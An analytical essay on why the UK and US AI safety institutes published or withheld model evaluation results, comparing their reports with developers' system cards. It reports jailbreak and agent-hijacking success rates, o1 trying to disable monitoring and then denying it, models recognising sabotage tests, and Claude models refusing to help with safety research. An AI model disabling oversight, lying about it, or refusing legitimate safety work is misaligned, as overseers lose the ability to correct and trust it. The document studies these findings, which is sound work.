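The findings on safeguards were the most worrying. The institute tested the four models other than Yellow, first by asking harmful questions directly and then by using fairly basic attacks. Without an attack, most of the models usually refused, though Green complied with up to 28 percent of the institute's private questions. With an attack, all four complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The institute separately checked harmless questions and found no substantial loss of accuracy, so the attacks probably did not make the answers useless.

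Each colour referred to the same model throughout, so readers could combine the results. Green, for example, was the most willing to answer harmful questions without an attack, but it was also the weakest at software tasks and slightly worse than the experts at science. A model that is easy to misuse matters less if it is not very capable. But readers could not match Green to a product, or tell later whether the company behind it had fixed the problem.

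The colours are also the best evidence about the institute's motives. All five models were already on sale, and the attacks used only the standard interface available to any paying customer, so there was no launch to protect and apparently little proprietary access. Concern about directing people to the weakest safeguards could justify hiding the names in that part of the report, but hardly in the part showing which model solved hacking puzzles written for high-school students. The simplest explanation is that the institute did not want to embarrass companies whose unreleased models it was trying to get. Politico had reported only a month earlier that three of those companies had yet to provide any. The institute may have had other motives, such as thinking its methods too new to support a public ranking, and it did stress that its results were only a snapshot.

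The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 hides the names in a different way, by pooling two years of tests to describe how the leading models are changing as a group. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the aims included strengthening transparency and cutting through "hype and misinformation". Leaving out the names does little to hinder those aims. A single developer could not easily produce such a report, because the developer would need early access to its rivals' models.

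The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the report is neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk, because the results come from controlled tests. Developers also take part voluntarily, so if one with weak safeguards stopped cooperating, the group could appear to improve without any model getting safer.

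The factsheet also describes the institute's work as giving the public "visible proof" of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development. The report proves that the institute has done a great deal of testing, but in one respect it is less informative than the May 2024 report, whose colour labels let readers follow individual models from test to test.

### What the private documents could settle

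The institute probably kept most results private because it depended on developers to give it access voluntarily, which is the explanation that best fits the public record. It explains why the institute didn't name some models that anyone could buy, but did publish named reports on two models that Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen to share early. The danger of publishing details probably better explains much of the silence on biology and chemistry, where the institute relied most on defence scientists. These judgements are based on what the institute did, and almost nothing is public about how it decided.

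The access agreements would be the most useful documents to see. If they let developers veto publication, then the institute withheld results largely as a condition of getting the models, and whether it should have accepted that condition is debatable. If they protect only trade secrets until launch, then ministers' appeal to commercial sensitivity was much weaker than it sounded, and somebody in government chose not to publish. A list of the models tested, with the dates on which developers gave or refused access, would show whether developers ever cooperated less after an unfavourable result. The drafts that the institute prepares before each test would also help, because it would be hard to blame a lack of time if a report on a named model was finished but never published.

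## Why did the US institute publish mainly on Chinese models?

The US institute last published a report on an American model in December 2024. It shifted to Chinese models in 2025, when the Trump administration told it to publish on them and apparently gave it no similar instruction for American ones. The administration reportedly told the institute to stop publishing assessments in mid-2026, too late to have caused the shift, but the secrecy that year made it less likely that the institute would return to reporting on American models.

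### The agreements with American developers

When NIST announced the institute's August 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, it said they covered access to models and research on how to measure and reduce risks, but it did not mention confidentiality or publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. They evidently did not rule out publication, since within four months the institute had published a joint report with the UK on a model from each company.

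In May 2026 the institute added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that these two partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs."

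NIST said the agreements were meant to share information, encourage developers to improve their products, and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. It did not list informing the public as a purpose. NIST also wrote that developers often supply versions of their models with weakened or no safeguards, that experts from across government may join the tests, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. These arrangements probably improve the tests, but they also increase the number of people who might object to publication.

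The confidentiality terms are unknown, and US law does not settle the question. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act covers cooperative research agreements between federal laboratories and companies. It forbids a laboratory to disclose its partner's confidential commercial information. It also allows, but does not require, the laboratory to protect commercially sensitive results for up to five years. NIST did not say in either announcement whether its agreements come under the act. Even if they do, a test score for a model already on sale is unlikely to be a trade secret.

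### Why Chinese models were easier to report on

The US institute, CAISI, can test most of the Chinese models it has written about without an agreement with their developers, because anyone can download them. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. Z.ai, the developer, had no say in the tests, and CAISI did not rely on early access that Z.ai could withdraw if it disliked the results.

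The institute doesn't need an agreement to test released American models either, so this is a weaker explanation than it seems. In 2025 it tested GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It could have written a report about any of the three, but it published their scores only for comparison with DeepSeek's.

The institute's instructions explain more. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of leading Chinese models, looking for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the instruction more broadly, as one to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. It also lists the capabilities of American systems among the things the institute had to assess, but doesn't mention publishing those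 assessments. The plan therefore already called for published reports on Chinese models, while someone had to decide separately whether a report on an American model was worth publishing.

The administration also had a commercial reason to prefer Chinese models as subjects. The Commerce Department, which oversees the institute, wants the world to buy American models and gains little from publishing their weaknesses. Commerce Secretary Lutnick responded to the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

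Another, better reason was that Z.ai had published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. For the main American models, readers could at least find the developer's account in system cards. A government report on GLM-5.2 therefore added more to public knowledge than a similar report on GPT-5.5 would have. This is a good reason to start with Chinese models, but it doesn't justify leaving the American system cards unchecked.

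### What the reports on Chinese models found

All the reports compare Chinese models with American ones, though the tests changed as models improved. The table gives one comparison from each of the five main reports.

| Report | Test | Chinese model | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Sept 2025 | Malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | Reference models: 8% |
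| Kimi K2 Thinking, Dec 2025 | Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 40% | GPT-5: 73.5%; Opus 4: 46.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Harder hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32%, partly estimated | GPT-5.5: 71%; Opus 4.6: 46% |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Building attacks on known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 57.2%; GPT-5.5: 40.7%; Opus 4.8: 38.1% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Simulated attack with 32 steps | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average, models not named in the text |

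The first DeepSeek evaluation was the broadest, covering three DeepSeek models and four American ones (the three already mentioned and GPT-5-mini) on 19 benchmarks. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, worked on DeepSeek's most secure model almost every time. The institute also tested agents, which are models that act for a user with tools such as email, by planting malicious instructions in the material they handled. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American models. In a simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or stole login details.

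Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" was right about these weaknesses and about hacking, but not about general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0 percent and GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent. Those figures come from CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi was also well behind GPT-5 at hacking, but slightly ahead of it on one set of mathematics problems. CAISI measured censorship as well, and found that Kimi went along with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

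For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI combined nine benchmarks into a single measure using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the institute's scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task.

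The institute concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. The institute's figure is more believable because the institute chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and kept some of them private. But the figure also depends on giving equal weight to five subjects, including mathematics, where the models were almost level.

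In July 2026 GLM-5.2 came closer to matching American models. CAISI judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, an American model only four months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when CAISI had it build attacks step by step. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, partly because CAISI left the American companies' extra filters on and added none to GLM-5.2. The results fairly reflect what a person who downloads GLM-5.2 gets, but they do not compare the models alone.

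GLM-5.2 also resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that the institute tried, and the institute reported this as plainly as the failures. It had also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The administration's politics probably influenced which models the institute wrote about, but there is little sign that they changed the findings.

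The joint CAISI and UK AISI report on Kimi K3 covers only cyber abilities. Its test simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The institutes took this as evidence that it could attack small, weakly defended companies if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

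The text of that report does not name the American models that averaged 28.5 steps or give their number. It adds that four publicly released models had completed the whole attack, the best of them in six and seven out of ten attempts, but does not name those either. The text shows that Kimi K3 is well behind, but readers cannot use it to check what Anthropic or OpenAI wrote about any particular model.

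### From the deleted web page to the withheld framework

On 11 May 2026, six days after the institute announced its new agreements, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had taken the announcement down. The department did not immediately explain the removal, and the link later led to the institute's own website. Copies of the text survive, so the deletion hid little. No public evidence connects it with the events of June.

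On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government these models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The framework would include nondisclosure requirements where appropriate.

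The order required these agencies only to consult NIST and did not mention the institute. It allowed officials to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but had no provision for telling the public. It also contained no instruction to stop publishing.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had separately directed the institute to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The institute would go on testing models and working with other agencies. The reported motive was concern that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

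Rivalry inside the government may also have contributed. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for both Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but nine days later Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a clash between them.

The White House finished the voluntary framework around 1 August and did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, on the group's website, Allen (2026) describes the suit and objects that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but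 Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, its legal basis, the list of trusted partners, and the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

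Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the government's grounds for withholding the seven-page framework as Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the act, which cover classified information, matters that another law keeps secret, and privileged material such as internal deliberations. Internal deliberation is a strange ground for withholding a document that officials had described as finished. The government did not cite Exemption 4, which protects companies' confidential business information, whereas British ministers relied mostly on commercial sensitivity. The American suit is about the rules for testing, so the public may not see any test results even if Protect Democracy wins.

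In November ABC News described reactions to the institute's informal reporting to the White House. Some critics feared its findings "could be altered or muted" to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money. By then the institute had not published an assessment for seven weeks.

### What did the June order forbid?

Nobody has published the order to stop, and the institute's three later assessments, of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, make the order's scope hard to work out. A blanket ban seems unlikely, because it would mean that a small office under close White House supervision broke the order twice within seven weeks, once in a joint publication with a foreign government.

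A temporary pause fits Gizmodo's wording but not the dates, because the agencies had until 1 August to set up the new system and both July reports came out before then.

The order might instead have covered only American models. This fits the choice of subjects in all three reports and would have let the institute keep following the Action Plan. But the GLM-5.2 report gives separate scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so any ban on American results was only partial in mid-July. Six days later, the text of the Kimi K3 report gave only an average. Officials may have tightened the rule by then, or the UK institute may have had its own reasons for leaving the names out.

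The institute most likely needed permission for each report and could get it for reports on Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but came out on 17 July, which would have left time for a review, though nine days is also an ordinary delay. If so, the order gave the White House control over any exception to the preference for Chinese models, but did not create that preference. By November, the Associated Press described the institute as having stopped altogether.

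### The security case for secrecy

By mid-2026 the government had good reasons to worry about publishing cyber results. The tests had once been mainly student puzzles, but one benchmark in the Kimi K3 report gave the strongest models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. On average, the models built attacks that could take over that software in 20 cases. With a precise public ranking on such tasks, criminals would know which model to try to misuse, and foreign spies would know which one to steal. Rival governments would also see how far ahead the United States was, and in which skills.

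Classified tests may also measure the real danger more accurately than any open benchmark, because they can draw on what the NSA knows about attackers and software flaws but cannot discuss in public. If the government published the threshold for a "covered" model, a developer could aim just below it. Because the system is voluntary, publication could make developers less willing to hand over unreleased models, the same risk that the UK institute faced.

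These arguments justify keeping the classified tests secret, and perhaps delaying scores for unreleased models, but not silence about released American models. The institute's own conduct also weakens them. If the main fear was guiding attackers to useful tools, the reports on Chinese models were the most dangerous to publish. In July the institute publicly reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the best freely downloadable model for cyber work and that its safeguards allowed it to help build attacks. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, whereas an American company can at least strengthen its filters or close an attacker's account.

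The institute was probably right to publish anyway, because defenders also need to know what attackers can download. But defenders need to know about American models for the same reason.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted most of the security case. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. He asked the administration to let the institute and the NSA work together and, "to the extent possible", to allow the institute's research to be published. He argued that open findings help other researchers and evaluators. His main example was the institute's work on DeepSeek, in which it had warned businesses against unsafe Chinese products. The request was modest, and officials could say they met it when they allowed the July reports to be published.

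Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), was more critical. In his letter to Lutnick of 13 August, he asked for the specific justification for blocking the institute's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that the institute no longer published results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the Action Plan had explicitly called for them.

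Khanna was right about the gap, but it began before the June order. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report had already left out censorship on 1 May, five weeks before the order became known. There is also no obvious security reason to withhold censorship results, since knowing how often a chatbot repeats party slogans would not help a hacker. Both letters rely mainly on the value of reports about China, so even the institute's defenders in Congress put little pressure on the administration to publish reports about American companies.

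The libertarian Cato Institute objected instead to secrecy about the standards for releasing models. In July it wrote that the government had evaluated models and companies had withheld and then re-released them, yet no one knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough (Cato Institute, 2026). In August, after the White House had finished its framework without publishing it, Cato warned that hidden rules create a risk of abuse and cronyism, and called on Congress to legislate instead (Cato Institute, 2026).

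This is the strongest of the three replies, because publishing a test score is much more dangerous than publishing the procedure for deciding who takes the test. The government could black out a technical threshold and release the rest. Without the rules, an outsider cannot tell whether officials treated two companies alike, which matters because the same government has already made Anthropic suspend access to one of its models.

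### A small budget and three leaders in a year

The institute's small budget and frequent changes of director made it easier to silence. It had $10 million a year, and in 2026 it kept losing directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director while keeping his existing job. A part-time acting director is badly placed to argue with the White House about publication, and staff who had seen Burns removed had little reason to try.

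But these troubles do not explain the choice of Chinese models. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it had already paid for the testing, which is much of the cost of a public report. It had also run American models through the same benchmarks as the Chinese ones, so a short report on GPT-5.5 would have needed little new work. The changes in leadership did not stop the institute from publishing when it had permission. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report came out within weeks of Burns's removal, the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports within days of Fall's resignation, and the GLM-5.3 report under an acting director. With more money, the institute could have tested more models more thoroughly, but it would still have needed permission to publish the results.

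## What did system cards tell the public about government tests?

The public may learn of a government test from the developer's system card even when the institute that ran it publishes nothing. In 2024 the institutes shared their initial findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Anthropic and on o1 with OpenAI before the models' release.

The public documents do not appear to settle whether an institute may draft or approve a card's wording, but two cards offer a small clue. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* introduced the joint British and American test with the phrase "as part of our continued effort to partner with external experts". Six weeks later, OpenAI (2024) introduced the institutes' test of o1 with the same phrase. The two competitors probably did not arrive at it independently. An institute may have suggested it to both, or someone at OpenAI may have copied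 Anthropic's card. The sentence told readers only that a test had taken place.

### What the cards included

The table covers five system cards and one that was missing at launch. Each card is the company's own document, including its account of the government test.

| Model and date of card | Institute | What the card included about the test | The institutes' own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | UK | That it took place, on a near-final version | None at the time |
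| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Oct 2024 | UK and US | That it took place | Joint report four weeks later |
| o1, Dec 2024 | UK and US | That it took place | Joint report 13 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no card at launch in March 2025 | Unknown | Nothing | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sept 2025 | UK | A subsection of about a page | Post about two months later |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | US (biology) | Length and subject, but no result | None |

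Readers had to guess at much from such short passages. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from the day of that model's launch, Stein-Perlman (2024) quoted the card's sentence about the UK test and concluded that the institute had probably received only the shallowest access. Stein-Perlman reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper, and that the card described its techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal to the company. This is weak evidence, since a company might leave out details for many reasons. But depth of access strongly affects how much a test can find, and the quoted passage gave readers no better evidence of it.

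### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded model on 22 October 2024. The system card says twice, in nearly the same words, that two governments had tested the model, but it gives no results. Readers of the card had to wait four weeks for the findings, until the joint report came out on 19 November.

The most important omission concerned safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that attacks known to work on the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still worked on the new one. Under one attack, which the UK institute had designed for the older model and did not adjust, the new model complied with 78 percent of a public set of harmful requests at the first attempt, and with 98 percent at least once in five attempts. The attack did not make the model's answers noticeably worse, as its accuracy on difficult science questions fell only from 60.6 to 60.1 percent. When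 the institute gave the model tools and harmful tasks to carry out, a simple attack raised its compliance rate from 13 to 84 percent.

In its own tests, the US institute also got the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tried. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions.

Anthropic's card has no comparable figure. Anthropic reported that its own testers found slightly lower overall rates of harm for the new model than for the older one, and that the new model was better at resisting planted instructions. The card also shows that correct refusals of toxic prompts in a public collection fell from 96 percent to 89 percent, though the new model wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts. These results are compatible with the institutes' findings, because a model can refuse most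 direct requests and still comply when someone knows how to attack it. But a reader with only the card would have thought the model harder to misuse than it was.

The omission is partly excusable. Anthropic had the institutes' initial findings, which may not have included the final numbers. The institutes also wrote that earlier research had found the same weakness in other public AI systems, so Anthropic was not hiding a defect unique to Claude. Still, it could have briefly mentioned the general finding if the access agreement allowed it.

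On capabilities, the government report mostly added numbers. Anthropic had written that the model was better at certain kinds of hacking exercise, without giving scores. The UK institute found that, given ten attempts at each task, the model solved 36 percent of those suited to someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The best comparison model solved 29 percent. The model scored 32.5 percent on the US institute's 40 public exercises, slightly below the best comparison model's 35 percent.

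These modest results are consistent with Anthropic's judgement that the model did not need stricter safeguards under the company's policy. But the institutes did not assess that judgement, and they warned readers not to treat their results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable to release.

The government text was also incomplete, because the UK institute withheld its findings on biology. The US institute reported that the model did worse than human experts on three of five sets of laboratory research questions, about as well on a fourth, and slightly better on the fifth, which covered DNA and protein sequences, when it could use software tools.

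*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, found "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards. That is fair for the safeguards but too strong for the biology results, because the US institute had tested practical research skills and said it had not tested knowledge of biological weapons.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI published its system card for o1 with the model on 5 December 2024. The card's only sentence on the institutes' tests ends with the words "not included in this report".

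The same card reports the results of two private testers, each in its own section. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who build and use them, gave o1 a goal and strongly urged it to pursue that goal. In 5 percent of runs where o1 had reason to think it was being watched and would be shut down, it tried to disable the monitoring. When Apollo confronted o1 about such actions, it nearly always denied them or made up an explanation. METR found that o1 did about as well as people given two hours per attempt on a set of long computer tasks, and warned that the model could probably do better with more work on the software around it.

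OpenAI probably didn't leave out the governments' results to avoid embarrassment, since it printed Apollo's findings and the governments' results were much milder. According to the institutes' summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 performed largely on par with the comparison models, except that it was better at some cryptography exercises. More likely, the institutes wanted to publish the results themselves or had not finished. In the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe running all their tests, finding remaining problems with their setup, and running everything again.

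OpenAI and the government testers came closest to disagreeing about hacking. OpenAI gave o1 twelve attempts at each of more than a hundred hacking exercises. It solved 46 percent of the high-school-level exercises, 13 percent of the college-level ones and 13 percent of the professional-level ones. This was no better than o1-preview, the version OpenAI had released in September, and the company again rated the cyber risk as low.

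In the US institute's test, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 exercises, against 35 percent for the best comparison model. It solved every exercise that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. The institutes' comparison models for the evaluation as a whole included o1-preview. Someone who read only the card would therefore have thought that o1 had made no progress at hacking, although the joint report showed a modest improvement.

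OpenAI's findings and the institutes' could both be right, because they came from different exercises and different versions of the model. OpenAI tested a near-final version, while the institutes had an earlier one that lacked some of the final safeguards and had trouble using tools. The institutes did not apply OpenAI's risk levels, so they did not dispute its "low" rating.

The clearest contradiction is between two government documents. In the technical report, o1 solved 46 percent of the UK institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, the same as the best comparison model. In the summary on NIST's website, it solved 36 percent, ten points behind that model. NIST updated the summary in February 2025, but it still has the lower figure. At least one of the numbers must be wrong, and the difference determines whether o1 matched the best comparison model or trailed it. Readers could find the mistake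 because the institutes had published both documents.

OpenAI disclosed more about biology than either government did. It rated o1 medium risk because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The US institute reported only that o1 did about as well as the best comparison models on multiple-choice research questions, and the UK institute again withheld its findings.

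The joint report also left out safeguard tests, which had produced the worst results a month earlier. Such tests would have had limited value on a version without its final protections, but omitting the tests meant readers had to rely on OpenAI's system card for evidence of how well o1 resisted attack.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

The cards became more important during the institutes' long silence after the o1 report, which is when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one.

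Google told Nolan and Kahn that the model had been tested before release, but did not answer their question about the institutes. They had good reason to ask, since Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute. By not answering, Google may have broken its promise at the Seoul summit to explain governments' role in assessing its models.

This was a worse failure than the one-sentence mentions of 2024. Readers of the o1 card at least knew that a government result existed and could look for it or request it, but the public could not tell whether either institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither the institutes nor British ministers provided that information.

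Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, when many people were already using the model. The public still has no government account to compare with the card.

Other companies besides Google also fell short that spring. Nolan and Kahn noted that OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing a card for it, and that critics had found Meta's safety report on Llama 4 too short and lacking in detail. A report that lacks detail can be harder to notice than a missing one because the company appears to have kept its promise, and most readers have no way of knowing if the report omits a government test.

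### Weaknesses found and repaired

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of how the two institutes had helped strengthen their safeguards. The institutes' testers looked for ways around the safeguards and reported what they found to the companies, which then made fixes. This work apparently uncovered the weaknesses that OpenAI fixed in GPT-5 before its release.

UK AISI's own post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is only a few paragraphs long. It says both companies gave the testers unusually deep access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. But it does not name a model or describe a weakness, and it refers readers to the companies' websites for more. The institute left the developers to describe its findings, as it had with system cards.

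These accounts are good evidence that private reporting can make models safer, but poor evidence of how often it does. A company has commercial and security reasons not to write about a weakness it has failed to fix, so the public heard mainly about successes. To judge the arrangement, readers would need to know how many weaknesses the institutes reported, how many the companies fixed before launch, and how many they chose not to fix.

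### The UK institute's tests of Claude models

System cards had become more detailed by September 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published that month, has a subsection of about a page on UK AISI's work, next to one on Apollo Research. On 26 November, UK AISI published its own account, *Investigating models for misalignment*, which covers Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. The full case study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), is 19 pages long and also covers OpenAI's GPT-5.

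The institute tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly sabotage safety research. It told each model that it had this role and gave it tasks such as writing training data that would make another model less inclined to preserve itself. A second AI model simulated the human user and the results of any tools the assistant used. The testers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the model was helping to change itself or another model, and whether it worked alone or with a user.

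The institute's post reports "no instances of research sabotage". According to the case study, an automated grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. Staff read a subset of these and judged them all to be false alarms, mostly cases where the model had given a reasonable justification for doing a task in a less than ideal way. Souly and colleagues cannot completely rule out that some were real attempts.

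A bigger problem is that the models may have behaved well because they suspected a test. When the institute ran ordinary coding tasks through its simulation, the models could hardly tell the results from real work. The best was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But when asked, they could reliably identify the sabotage scenarios as tests. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test in 27 percent of cases, or 36 percent when it reasoned before answering. For the early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 13 and 17 percent. The post explains the problem in general terms but does not give these rates.

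The institute also found, unexpectedly, that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help with safety research. The reasons they gave included that a model should be able to report wrongdoing and that they should not take part in their own training. Such refusals also occurred in the institute's everyday work. Sonnet 4.5, for example, declined to help format some text for this study on the grounds that the research involved deception. Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, but it could still slow safety work that relies on these models.

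The institute wrote this account itself, but the account was not fully independent of Anthropic. The institute built its simulation on Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, and used Sonnet 4.5 to play the user, even when Sonnet 4.5 was also the model under test. It changed Petri substantially after finding that the original produced unrealistic situations.

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 also mentions a government test that the UK post does not. CAISI spent at least two to three days of a one-week period checking whether the model could suggest accurate biological procedures and new ideas for biological threats. Anthropic gives no result for this test, and CAISI has not published one.

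The government result would have been useful because the company's own findings were close to its warning level. In one trial, experts planned how to reconstruct a difficult virus, and those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio above 2 would be an important sign of growing capability. The card also reports that a private expert found some of the model's ideas for enhanced biological threats credible. Anthropic published that unwelcome finding, so it more likely left out the government result because CAISI wanted it kept private or the access agreement required this than because Anthropic disliked the result.

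Developers also affect what the public learns through the access they give testers. In the case study, Anthropic let the institute read the Claude models' full reasoning, but the institute did not have GPT-5's. GPT-5 also writes less while it uses tools. Unlike the Claude models, it never mentioned in the text available to testers that it might be in a test, but its full reasoning may have contained similar suspicions.

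## How far can a developer's own report be trusted?

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a figure for biological risk just under its own warning level, and readers had no government figure to compare it with. How much they should have trusted it depends partly on what Anthropic stood to gain from it and partly on how much the company disclosed about how it produced the figure.

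### Playing down danger and playing up ability

A developer that finds its model too dangerous has to delay it, restrict it or spend money on safeguards, perhaps while a rival releases something similar. It therefore benefits from finding the model safe enough to sell. This incentive can distort a report even if nobody lies. Staff can choose the easier of two tests, give up on an attack after a week, or interpret an ambiguous result in the company's favor. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies under evaluation, in AI and elsewhere, have strong incentives to game audits and influence the reporting.

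A developer also gains from making its model sound powerful, because that attracts customers, as well as investors who expect further progress. This incentive can inflate scores, and the US institute found that DeepSeek's choice of tests made its model look better than it was. The incentive can also make warnings attractive, because a company that announces its model is alarmingly good at hacking also tells software firms that the model is very good with code.

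A common defence of system cards is that they contain a lot of bad news, and that a report against its author's interest deserves more belief than a favourable one. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its models, is a good test of this. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* picks out several uncomfortable disclosures, including that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had left unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, says the company also raised its ratings for two of four kinds of risk, though neither went above "low". One of the increases followed the discovery of an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content.

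Admitting that a filter had a hole for most of a year does not help sell a model, so the desire to sound powerful does not explain these admissions. Candour does help the reputation of a company that presents itself as careful, but a company that wanted only the reputation could have admitted to something less embarrassing. By contrast, a warning about a model's raw ability may be true, but publishing it is weak evidence of honesty because it also advertises the model.

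Costly action by a developer is better evidence than a warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made roughly this argument in an October 2026 reply to the critic Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply, in which Amodei lists safety steps that cost the company money, including very strong safeguards on biology. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but suspects that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act. A filter that turns away legitimate biologists presumably loses sales, so a company that only wanted its model to sound dangerous would have little reason to build one.

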